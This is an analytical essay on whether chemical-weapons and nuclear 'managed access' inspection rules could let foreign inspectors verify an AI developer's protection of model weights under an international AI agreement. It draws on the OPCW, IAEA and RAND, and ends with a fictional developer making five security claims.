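# Managed access: could chemical weapons inspection techniques let foreign inspectors check an AI developer's security?

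## Challenge inspections, complementary access and the security of AI developers

Managed access is the set of rules under which a state lets foreign inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they do not need to see. The host may cover a machine or close a room, but it must then find another way to answer the inspectors' concern. Diplomats wrote these rules for chemical and nuclear inspections in the 1990s, with military bases and commercial plants in mind. Researchers have since proposed treaties on artificial intelligence that would use the same kind of inspection. The AI developers covered by such treaties hold secrets that a rival state would want to steal, and a foreign inspector inside the building could help with the theft.

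### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the convention had 193 member states in December 2025, and the last declared stockpiles were destroyed in 2023. Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that members have declared.

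Undeclared places are harder to check, and Article IX of the treaty provides challenge inspections for them. Any member may request one, at short notice, at any facility or location on another member's territory, but the OPCW's staff cannot start one. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, finds the request frivolous or abusive and votes to stop it by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

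Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's Director-General picks a team, as small as the job permits, from inspectors designated for challenge inspections. The team cannot include nationals of the requesting state or of the inspected state (the one whose territory the team enters, and which speaks for the site's owner). The requesting state may, however, send an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. An admitted observer may talk to the home embassy throughout, make recommendations to the team and hear its findings, but sees only as much of the site as the inspected state allows. This arrangement is probably tolerable at a chemical plant, but at an AI developer the observer would represent the accusing state, which could well be the one with the most to gain from a theft.

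A challenge inspection is limited to clarifying the concern named in the request. The request must specify the treaty provisions at issue and include the information behind the concern. Inspectors may not seek or document clearly unrelated material. They report the facts they found and assess how much access and cooperation they received. The OPCW's secretariat keeps the detailed information under safeguards.

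### A right that no state has used

No challenge inspection has ever taken place. In February 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, noted in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* that no member had triggered one, and in June Scher (2026) wrote in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the right to request one "has not yet been exercised".

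Sudan is the case most likely to change this. In March, the United States told the Executive Council in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) that chemical weapons use in Sudan in 2024 had violated the treaty, and asked the country to declare any production facilities and munitions. Sudan has set up a national committee to investigate, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* reports that the committee's interim report circulated at the OPCW's July session. On 23 November the OPCW's Director-General said that some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language story from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such a request is a much milder step than a challenge inspection, which falls under the same article. A week later the council was still examining the allegations,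 according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). No challenge inspection had been publicly reported by the end of November 2026.

FDD gives two reasons why no state has used the challenge inspection: the accused state might refuse access, and it might retaliate with requests of its own. Scher describes the inspection as carrying no right of refusal, which is compatible with FDD's view that refusal is likely. The annex obliges the inspected state to provide access, but the OPCW cannot force entry, and a public refusal would expose that weakness. FDD suspects that this risk is why members did not press for an investigation inside Russia after the poisonings of a former double agent in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020.

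Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared inspection arrangements across 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They argue, as a third explanation, that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria fits this pattern. It had Russia's backing and had been party to the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than four years when a gas attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. Two years later, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as uncharted territory.

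These explanations are hard to test because they concern something that did not happen. They all place the obstacle before inspectors reach the site, so the lack of inspections is poor evidence for or against the techniques inspectors would use once inside. Israel's position is better evidence. It signed the treaty in 1993 but has never ratified it. Among the reasons FDD lists is the fear of challenge inspections at Israel's nuclear facilities, which would threaten its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Israel has other reasons too, but it has so far declined to rely on managed access to protect a very valuable secret.

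Practical experience of managed access therefore comes from exercises, in which states and the OPCW have rehearsed challenge inspections, and from other treaties.

### Complementary access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has the most practical experience. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put its work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Most of this work is routine checking of declared material. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a weapons programme largely outside the places they usually visited, which showed the limits of such checking. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a state may choose to sign and that gives the agency access to many more places. IAEA visits to these places are called complementary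 access.

The purpose of such a visit depends on the kind of place. At nuclear sites, mines and stores of material, inspectors may check for undeclared nuclear material or activity. At a facility that the state has declared closed, they may confirm that it is out of use. Elsewhere, for instance at a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, they may resolve a question about the state's declarations or an inconsistency in them, but they normally have to give the state a chance to explain first.

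Inspectors usually give 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons for the visit. The notice period drops to two hours when they are already on a nuclear site for other work and want to look at another building there. Officials of the inspected state may accompany them, as long as this causes no delay.

The IAEA itself decides when to request complementary access, so unlike a challenge inspection, the visit doesn't require a government to make an accusation, and no observer from a rival state attends. These political differences probably largely explain why complementary access is used regularly and challenge inspections have never been used. Nuclear inspectors also have a physical advantage, because uranium and plutonium leave traces that a cloth swab can pick up.

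### What an AI developer has to protect

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on their own chips without paying for the training. They can also retrain the copy to remove the restraints the developer built in. The developer keeps the original and may not notice the theft.

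Developers worry most about theft by states, because a state can combine hacking with bribery, coercion, tampering with suppliers and physical entry. The usual standard for judging defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a set of weights and defined five security levels (SL), each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

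| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

In 2024 the RAND team judged SL5 out of reach, and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. In 2025 a group called the SL5 Task Force began to turn the level into designs and requirements for data centres. Its work is aimed at helping developers build such sites, which is a separate problem from proving to a foreign government that a site meets the standard.

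### Why a rival would want to check

Suppose two governments agree to limit the most capable AI models, or to let only supervised sites run them. The limit fails if a third state or a criminal group steals the weights, because the thief can then run the model where neither government can see it. An agreement to share a model has much the same weakness, since each partner depends on the other's security. Each government therefore has reason to ask what security controls the other's developers have in place, such as encryption, two-person approval for access, or a cap on the data that can leave a building, and also has reason to doubt the answer.

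Existing proposals come close to this problem but don't quite address it. The fullest is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They explicitly model its challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty. A party may request an inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the decision, and both the inspected and the requesting party must approve the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

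Under the draft treaty, an inspection needs consensus in an executive council that at first has two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft's trigger for inspections is also a poor fit for security, because it defines dangerous activities as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. That definition covers a hidden cluster of chips much more clearly than a badly guarded server room.

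The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to take "absolute care" of the host's sensitive information and to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. Yet its next paragraph has the treaty's technical body give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, with nothing filtered or withheld. If the host were an American developer, any detail in the inspection record would reach Beijing. The OPCW keeps the detail inside its secretariat, which looks much safer for the host. However, the draft is meant to reassure two governments that do not trust each other or, very likely, any secretariat, and Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

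Other proposals borrow less from the precedent. Scher, in the 2026 paper, suggests international search warrants for properties, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted, and cites the challenge inspection as a model for preventing the target from being tipped off. Scher also lists preventing the spread of certain AI models among the paper's 28 measures, but says it is not verification in the usual sense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. They propose that unusual patterns in computing activity trigger a challenge automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse each other. That is a sensible response to the non-use of challenge inspections, but it would do little for security, because weak protection need not show up as unusual computing activity.

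They also point to a staffing problem. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and the industry would want to hire anyone able to do the inspections. An inspector could leave to work for a competitor and take along knowledge of how the last site was laid out.

The main difficulty is that inspectors remember what they learn. To confirm that two people must approve every copy of the weights, an inspector would ordinarily want to know which system enforces the rule, where it runs and who the approvers are. These details are collateral information, meaning facts learned beyond the one being inspected, and each would help an attacker choose a machine to break into or an employee to bribe. Collecting enough of them amounts to mapping the developer's networks, buildings and staff. The question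 is whether managed access can let foreign inspectors confirm a security claim without also allowing this mapping.

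## Managed access: the right to conceal and the duty to demonstrate

The legal text of managed access takes up only paragraphs 38 to 52 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes under the title *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. None of these paragraphs defines the term in a sentence, but together they set out what the host may hide and what it owes the inspectors in return.

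### What each side owes

The inspected state must admit the inspectors inside the requested perimeter, the boundary that the accusing state asked for. It then negotiates with them over how much they may see of each place inside, which tasks they perform, which tasks it performs for them, and what information it supplies. The inspected state chooses which gates they use, and it can allow a flight over the site but doesn't have to.

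In this bargaining, the host must allow as much access as it can, taking account of any constitutional rules on property and searches. Those rules can slow an inspection down. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through a fictional challenge inspection. According to the book, if the owner of an American site refuses entry, the government needs a criminal warrant that specifies where the inspectors want to go and why, and a site with three unwilling owners requires three warrants. Most other countries' laws do not require a warrant.

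The host may also take the measures it needs to protect national security. It may not use national security or its constitution to hide a treaty violation, but inspectors kept out of a room cannot directly tell whether it is doing so.

When the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the concern by other means. It must try to show that each building, container, vehicle or object the inspectors have not fully seen plays no part in the suspected violation. Part X suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway, and allows other methods. For example, a host with a secret radar in a warehouse could keep the radar under a sheet but raise the sheet far enough to show that there are no chemical drums beneath it.

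The inspectors accept limits too. They may use only the methods they need, starting with the least intrusive ones they find acceptable. They must consider any changes to their plan that the host proposes, at any stage, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The host has a duty only to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. If the inspectors still have doubts after that effort, the host has met its duty, but the accusation remains unresolved.

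Part X also has no rule for settling a disagreement about a particular room. According to Tucker's summary of the workshop, the host can use a managed access technique only if the inspection team agrees. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives the host a right to take protective measures and lets it decide whether to lift a shroud. Since the inspectors cannot force a door, the host would probably get its way on the spot and the inspectors would record the disagreement in their report.

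### Seven ways to hide something

Paragraph 48 lists the measures a host may take to protect sensitive installations and confidential data:

- taking sensitive papers out of offices
- shrouding (covering) sensitive displays, stores and equipment
- shrouding sensitive items such as computers and electronic systems
- logging off computers and switching off devices that display data
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's control lists, or their breakdown products, are present
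- random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms and contents within a building
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

The list is open-ended, so a host can propose other measures. Its drafters had chemical plants and military bases in mind, where inspectors lose little if a computer screen is blank because they have come to look for drums, reactors and munitions. The drafters also limited the protection to matters unrelated to chemical weapons. A similar condition is awkward to apply to an AI developer because its secrets are the subject of the inspection.

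### Refusal, full access and facility agreements

An accused state that turned the inspectors away would be in breach of the convention, whatever its reasons. But it can manage their access, as the international lawyer Masahiko Asada explains in Thakur and Haru's collection *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), by limiting how soon they get in and how closely they look. It can cover a machine, for example, provided it tries to show that the machine is irrelevant.

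At the other extreme, a host that gives full access withholds nothing, so it does not have to offer a substitute. Most real inspections would probably mix the two, with the host opening the canteen and car park but covering the laboratory.

By contrast, the host and the OPCW settle a facility agreement before inspectors arrive. These agreements are for routine inspections of declared sites. Pearson (1997) explains in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* that they limit the risk to commercial and national security secrets while guaranteeing inspectors the access they need. The treaty requires an agreement for sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents. Sites in the next category need one unless both sides agree to do without it, and for the rest it is optional. If a site with an agreement undergoes a challenge inspection, the inspectors move freely within the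 agreed limits, and managed access governs anything beyond them.

The facility agreement may well be a better model than managed access for checking an AI developer's security. Managed access is most useful at undeclared sites, where the two sides must improvise within days. A developer that claims to protect its model weights operates at a known site, so it could involve its own security staff and agree with the inspectorate months in advance on what inspectors would see.

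### A host that covers everything

Suppose a host shrouds every machine, switches off every screen and empties every desk. The list of permitted measures includes all these steps and sets no limit on their use. But the host must then give a demonstration for every covered object, and it has little time to do so because the inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

If the host makes no real effort to explain what it has covered, it has broken the treaty's rules on access, whatever is under the shrouds. The inspectors can report that, but they cannot infer from it that the site made chemical weapons. If the host makes a serious effort that falls short, it may not have broken the treaty at all, but the inspectors still have no grounds for clearing the site. Tucker's participants listed this deadlock, in which the two sides cannot agree on how much access the concern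 requires, as one of two ways a challenge inspection can end without an answer. The other is a vague request that leaves the team unsure what to look for.

How suspicious the covers look depends on how much an innocent host would have covered. A host might reasonably cover nearly everything at an air base full of secret aircraft, but doing the same at a fertiliser plant would look odd. The workshop participants thought inspectors would naturally doubt a host's use of managed access and grow suspicious when it seemed excessive. They also expected a real violator to keep the team out of the incriminating building altogether, since refusing to cooperate would do less political damage than being caught. But refusing access to a building is weak evidence of a violation on its own, because honest hosts also have reasons to refuse.

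The inspectors' main remedy is their report, which must assess the host's cooperation, including how far it let the team do its job. Tucker adds that the report should include a detailed chronology of access and the recommendations of the accusing state's observer. The host sees a draft within 20 days and may mark information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep inside the OPCW's secretariat. The secretariat makes the changes it can, but at its own discretion, so the host cannot veto the account of its behaviour. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what to conclude from the report.

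Tucker's summary reflects some participants' frustration that people wrongly treat managed access as a panacea, when only the host ever asks for it and it offers the inspection team few if any benefits. That is true once the inspectors are on site, but managed access benefits them earlier, because states with secrets would hardly have agreed to inspections anywhere on their territory without some right to conceal things. Asada treats managed access as a necessary compromise between two conflicting interests, and thinks the decisive question is whether inspectors could still reach the right equipment. Chemical production is hard to clean up, so a team that reached the reaction vessel would have a good chance of finding traces even after days of delay.

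### The nuclear version

The IAEA took managed access from the chemical treaty. In April 1993, three months after that treaty opened for signature, an advisory group recommended that the agency draw on Part X, including managed access, for investigating possible undeclared nuclear sites. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, volume 1) records the objections. India thought the chemical treaty too new to copy, Algeria thought it too different from nuclear safeguards, and Mexico argued that its legal framework did not apply to another field. The United States endorsed the recommendation.

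Nuclear inspectors already used a limited form of managed access. Under existing agreements, a state could ask the IAEA to treat a commercially sensitive process step as a closed zone and to account for the material going in and out. The IAEA's secretariat therefore left managed access out of its first draft of the Model Additional Protocol. It added an article on managed access to the second draft because the protocol would open many more places to inspectors.

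Article 7 of the final text allows a state to request managed access in order to:

- prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons
- meet safety or physical protection requirements
- protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information

These arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve questions about the state's declarations.

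The second volume of the history (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) shows that the negotiators argued mostly about the grounds for concealment. Germany wanted to protect classified information, and Mexico anything confidential or restricted. The Netherlands objected that a state could classify whatever it liked. The secretariat insisted on a closed list of reasons because an unlimited right would undermine the new access, and the United States also wanted the list kept short. Australia first proposed national security as a ground, then opposed the phrase because states could interpret it in too many ways. The final text mentions neither classified information nor national security, which makes it considerably narrower than Part X.

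Physical protection, meaning guards, barriers and similar measures, was included at Belgium's suggestion. Germany cited site maps that may not leave the premises as an example. Australia pointed out that some states in tense regions guard their sites unusually heavily, and that both sides would benefit from keeping the specifics confidential if an inspector did not need them. This makes sense for an inspector looking for uranium, but an inspector of security would be there to examine those specifics.

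The protocol also divides decisions more clearly than the chemical treaty does. The state decides what is commercially sensitive, for example, and the agency decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to state the agency's role in this, but the chairman replied that it was already generally understood, and Rosenthal and colleagues found no exceptions to that understanding in the record. A nuclear host therefore has less freedom to conceal everything than a chemical host does. Its efforts alone can't satisfy the protocol, because the agency must still be able to get the assurance it needs.

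How much assurance is enough remains a matter of judgement. Germany argued during the talks that nobody can establish the absence of something. The secretariat answered that it could establish absence at a specific location, even if not for a whole country. The word "credible" came from the United States.

A state may tell the agency in advance which places might need managed access. South Africa thought it impractical to require this, because a state could hardly keep the information up to date for every building, and the final text makes it voluntary. In field trials, however, the secretariat found that states provided the information easily and that it helped avoid surprises.

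### The American exclusion

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, as one of its recognised nuclear powers, to accept full inspection. It still signed a version of the protocol in 1998, partly to persuade other states to accept theirs. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) describes an extra clause in this version, called the national security exclusion. Under this clause, the United States applies the whole protocol except where doing so would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to associated locations and information. A companion clause lets the United States use managed access to protect these instead.

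If American officials use the managed access clause for a building, they must still give the agency some way to reach its conclusion, but if they invoke the exclusion clause, the protocol does not apply to the building and they have nothing to demonstrate. In 2002 the American ambassador to the IAEA informed the agency by letter that the decision to exclude a building was a "unilateral prerogative", closed to challenge or review, and that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both clauses. The United States would also declare only activities to which it could give enough access for the agency to verify the declaration. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, assured the Senate that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception", but only the United States could judge whether it was keeping to that assurance.

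The Senate approved the protocol in March 2004 on condition that the president certify several precautions, including counterintelligence training and a vulnerability assessment of each sensitive site. The protocol was in force by 2009.

This kind of exclusion does little harm in the American nuclear case, because everybody knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and inspectors aren't there to find out whether it does. The stated purpose of letting the IAEA in was largely to help it develop techniques for use elsewhere. Under an AI agreement with the same kind of exclusion, the United States and China would each be relying on inspections to check the other's compliance. But the weights of a leading model could easily count as a matter of direct national security significance, so either side could lawfully exclude every building the inspectors needed to see.

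The American rules for running a visit are a more promising model. The Commerce Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, require a US government host team at every visit. The team, not the company, removes papers and shrouds equipment. Its leader consults the company and then agrees with the inspectors on what they may look at. If these measures prevent the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to find alternatives. No document, photograph or sample leaves the site without the team's consent.

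The regulations also bar inspectors from certain records, including pricing, sales, most research data and personnel files, unless the team leader decides that inspectors need them for the purpose of the visit. An AI developer could use the protection for personnel files almost unchanged, since a foreign recruiter would want a list of employees and their roles. However, the company would have to trust its own government with everything, because the host team sees the information withheld from inspectors.

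### Rehearsals

British officials had pressed for challenge inspections since the early 1980s. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (1984) called them essential for catching violations that regular visits to declared sites would miss. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *disarmament policy*, the concept diplomats later discussed in Geneva came largely from a 1986 British proposal. By June 1989, according to Hansard (1989), Britain was running trial inspections at military facilities and had given the other negotiators a paper on them.

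The programme ran for two years and comprised six practice inspections at government sites. Its aim, according to Hansard (1990), was to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security, particularly at sensitive sites. Part X strikes the same balance. Britain presented its analysis of the results in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990). Further papers followed in 1991, one on two joint exercises with Germany and another on civil chemical plants (CBW Events, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*). In July 1991 the United States proposed its own rules for challenge inspections, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia (Hansard, 1991). The negotiators who completed the treaty in 1992 could therefore draw on several years of British trials.

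John Walker of the Foreign Office presented the lessons of the British trials at Tucker's workshop. The main one was that no building is too sensitive to allow some form of access, provided the host prepares it carefully. This is the best evidence that managed access can work at secret sites, but the claim is modest because "some form of access" could mean a glance through a doorway, which may not be enough to answer the accusation. Britain was also assessing its own trials, at its own sites, after years of promoting the idea.

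Walker warned inspectors that it is easy to miss important clues, which suggests that some teams did. The list does not state whether the organisers planted violations for the teams to find, or how many the teams missed. It also does not name the sites or describe any secrets that inspectors picked up. The missing information about secrets matters most for an AI developer, because officials who covered up a building can report that they felt in control of what the visitors saw, but only the visitors know what they worked out from it.

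Walker advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no specific security concern, because openness makes them more credible when they do have to conceal something. But when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt that it was leading them.

One British exercise tested deliberate spying by giving the person playing the accusing state's observer an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The confinement presumably stopped the spying, but at a real inspection it would have given the accusing state a propaganda victory. The workshop advised giving the observer enough access to vouch for the inspectors' work, which means a host must accept some risk of espionage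 to get a believable result.

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had held their own trials, some with people from the OPCW. The details Tucker records are mostly unflattering. In Brazil some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard, which was a handicap because the two sides had to negotiate over every room. An inspection at a commercial chemical plant coincided with a shift change, and dozens of vehicles left before the team could check them all. Hosts at American military sites tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible.

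All these exercises used teams of around ten people. The workshop's fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex called for 30 inspectors, and nobody had rehearsed an inspection that large. Another chapter in Thakur and Haru's collection, by the Australian chemist Robert Mathews, mentions an exercise that simulated the whole process, from the accusing state's request and the emergency session of the Executive Council to the final report.

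## When the secret is the thing being inspected

In those rehearsals the inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, while the hosts were mostly protecting something else, such as military equipment or a commercial process. A host could cover a radar without getting in the way of the search. An AI developer whose security is under inspection is in a worse position. The main objection to using managed access there runs as follows:

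1. Managed access lets a host hide only things unrelated to the subject of the inspection.
2. In a security inspection, the sensitive things are the security controls, and they are the subject.
3. The host therefore has nothing it may hide. It must either show the inspectors how its defences work or leave their question unanswered.

### Does the objection hold?

The rule about unrelated things comes from Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Paragraph 46 protects sensitive equipment, information and areas "not related to chemical weapons", and paragraph 48 uses the same phrase for the confidential data that a host may withhold from inspectors. If an AI treaty used this wording but replaced "chemical weapons" with "the security of model weights", a developer could shroud its sales figures but not its access lists.

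But the chemical treaty is less strict than the objection assumes. The host's separate right to protect national security covers even matters related to chemical weapons, as long as the host doesn't use it to conceal a violation. The limit on sample analysis is stronger evidence, because it applies even to a sample from the reactor under suspicion. Inspectors may learn only whether the sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products, and everything else about it stays secret. The IAEA's Additional Protocol likewise lets a state protect information that would help others build nuclear weapons, even though that information is closely related to the subject of the inspection.

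So the drafters of an AI agreement would have precedents for letting a host hide details of the security controls being inspected. Whether inspectors would then have anything left to check is harder to say, and depends on how much of a control is really secret.

Some details of a developer's security are already public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the main controls around its weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Presumably an attacker gains little from knowing that an employee needs a colleague's approval. Other controls work only if few people know about them. RAND (2024), in the report that defined the five security levels, lists honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when somebody opens it. Most employees would not know which honeypots were in use, though many of RAND's experts thought honeypots ineffective.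 At SL4, RAND adds monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A developer that hides these controls from its own staff will not show them to a foreign inspector, but it can leave them out of the claims it asks inspectors to confirm.

Most of the collateral information lies between these extremes. For instance, an approval rule would still work if everyone knew its server and approvers.

The inspectors may not need such details, because a claim about a control can be much narrower than a description of it. For example, inspectors could test the claim that two people must approve every copy of the weights. A description would also cover how, where and by whom the rule is enforced. If inspectors can test the claim without learning those details, the host can still keep plenty secret and the objection fails.

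*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the same point in general terms, saying that a check that demonstrates compliance and reveals nothing else may involve no trade-off between transparency and security. Its historical examples are less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks could have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would learn about the security apparatus around his regime and that foreign powers could use that knowledge to attack it. An AI developer would have more reason to worry, because inspectors would be there specifically to examine its security.

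Narrow claims also have a drawback in security inspections that they don't have in chemical ones. Finding nerve agent harms the violator, but when inspectors find that a server lacks a required control, a rival government learns where to break in, and the server's owner may only have missed an update. The developer would want time to fix the fault before the inspectors reported it. But a developer that can always make repairs first will always pass, and the rival government will learn little about its security between inspections.

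### Four claims about one rule

A host could make four different claims about the rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights: that the rule exists, that it covers everything it should, that it is operating now, and that it would stop a capable attacker.

A control's existence is the easiest thing to show about it. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, and the same is true of a control. Inspectors could watch the system refuse one employee's request for a copy, then allow it once a second employee approves. A written policy would be weaker evidence. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend that audits test what an organisation has implemented and not just its documents. They also find that regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether AI companies meet security standards.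 Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from that conclusion, though RAND put the paper through independent review.

If the host covers most of the screen, the demonstration reveals little more than two employees' faces and the look of some software. It doesn't prove much either, because the host could have set up the rule on one machine just for the demonstration.

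Inspectors begin mapping the developer's systems when they check that the rule applies to every copy of the weights. They need to know how many copies there are and which machines, accounts and emergency procedures could produce another. RAND's experts warned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people, for instance in the legal department, bypass several layers of defence in an emergency. RAND also notes that a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure extra copy, however good the defences are elsewhere.

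To check coverage, inspectors would naturally want a complete inventory and a search for anything missing from it. Before chemical inspectors enter a site, the host must give them something similar, a map or sketch of all the structures there, drawn to scale. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a full network diagram, which is probably the document an attacker would most want.

Coverage partly means that no copy exists outside the rule. Such negative claims are harder to verify than positive ones because no single demonstration can prove them. Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors deal with this. They build their work around sites, objects and people that the host has declared, search those declarations for omissions and inconsistencies, and count inputs that exist in a known, finite quantity, such as computing power. The more computing power the declared activities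 account for, the less remains for hidden ones. Counting inputs works better for finding secret training runs than for finding stray weights, because a copy of the weights can sit on a portable drive and uses almost no computing power until somebody runs it.

To show that the rule is operating now, the host could repeat the demonstration on a machine and at a time the inspectors choose. It could also let them read the approval log. The log would cover months instead of minutes, but it would reveal who copies the weights, who approves the copies and what hours they work.

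Either kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, production systems should install critical security updates within seven days, so the software that inspectors test one week may be different the next. Gekker and colleagues want continuous validation in addition to periodic audits, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also stresses continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. Continuous checking by a foreign inspectorate would require resident inspectors or a permanent data feed, and either would probably reveal more than an occasional visit.

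### A weakness leaves no trace

The claim that the rule would stop a capable attacker is much harder to verify than the other three, because it means that no route to the weights exists, including routes nobody has thought of. Chemical inspectors also have to check that something is absent, but the chemicals they look for leave residues. A security weakness may be an ordinary line of code or an ordinary employee with debts, and it leaves no comparable trace.

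The three ways of coping with negative claims help little here. A developer cannot declare a flaw it has not discovered. Its declaration will look consistent without the flaw, and inspectors have no fixed total of flaws to count down from. RAND assumes that attackers have methods still unknown to security experts. It also cites an earlier RAND study of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to their maker. In that study, the median time between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it too was five years.

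Red-teaming, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission, is the best evidence available. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the red team gets the system's design, its code and employee credentials, and can ask for nearly anything else that would help. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. A successful break-in disproves the security claim, but a failed attempt shows the developer only that its defences held against one team with one budget.

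Gekker and colleagues argue that government red teams can do better than commercial ones because they can draw on real intelligence. That is plausible when the team comes from the developer's own government. A team from the rival state would need the same access as a thief. It would also have good reason to hold back its best methods and hide any weakness it found, so a reported failure would not reassure anyone.

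Experts also disagree about how much security would be enough. Of the 32 RAND interviewed, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anthropic put state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its 2025 protections, and said it was not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it did cover. An inspectorate that certified a developer as safe from a leading state would be claiming more than Anthropic claimed for its own protections.

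Yet a rival government most wants to know whether the developer's security would withstand an attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers keeping a model's weights in a few data centres so that outsiders can monitor all use of the model. Another party would then need to verify that the weights were secure, including against insiders. Inspectors could probably confirm that the controls experts consider important are in place, what they cover and whether they are running. Each government would have to judge for itself whether those controls were strong enough. It would have little data to go on, since Gekker and colleagues' list of research projects still includes finding out whether organisations that score well in assessments suffer fewer security incidents.

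### A fictional developer and its five claims

Suppose a developer called Larch has three sites and 2 terabytes of weights for a model it uses only internally. Two hundred machines can reach the weights. Forty employees have standing access, so they don't have to apply each time. Larch's government has agreed that foreign inspectors may check five claims about how the company protects the weights.

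All five have a basis in published guidance, and RAND's list is the fullest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the SL5 Task Force's first draft of requirements for the highest security level. Its contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

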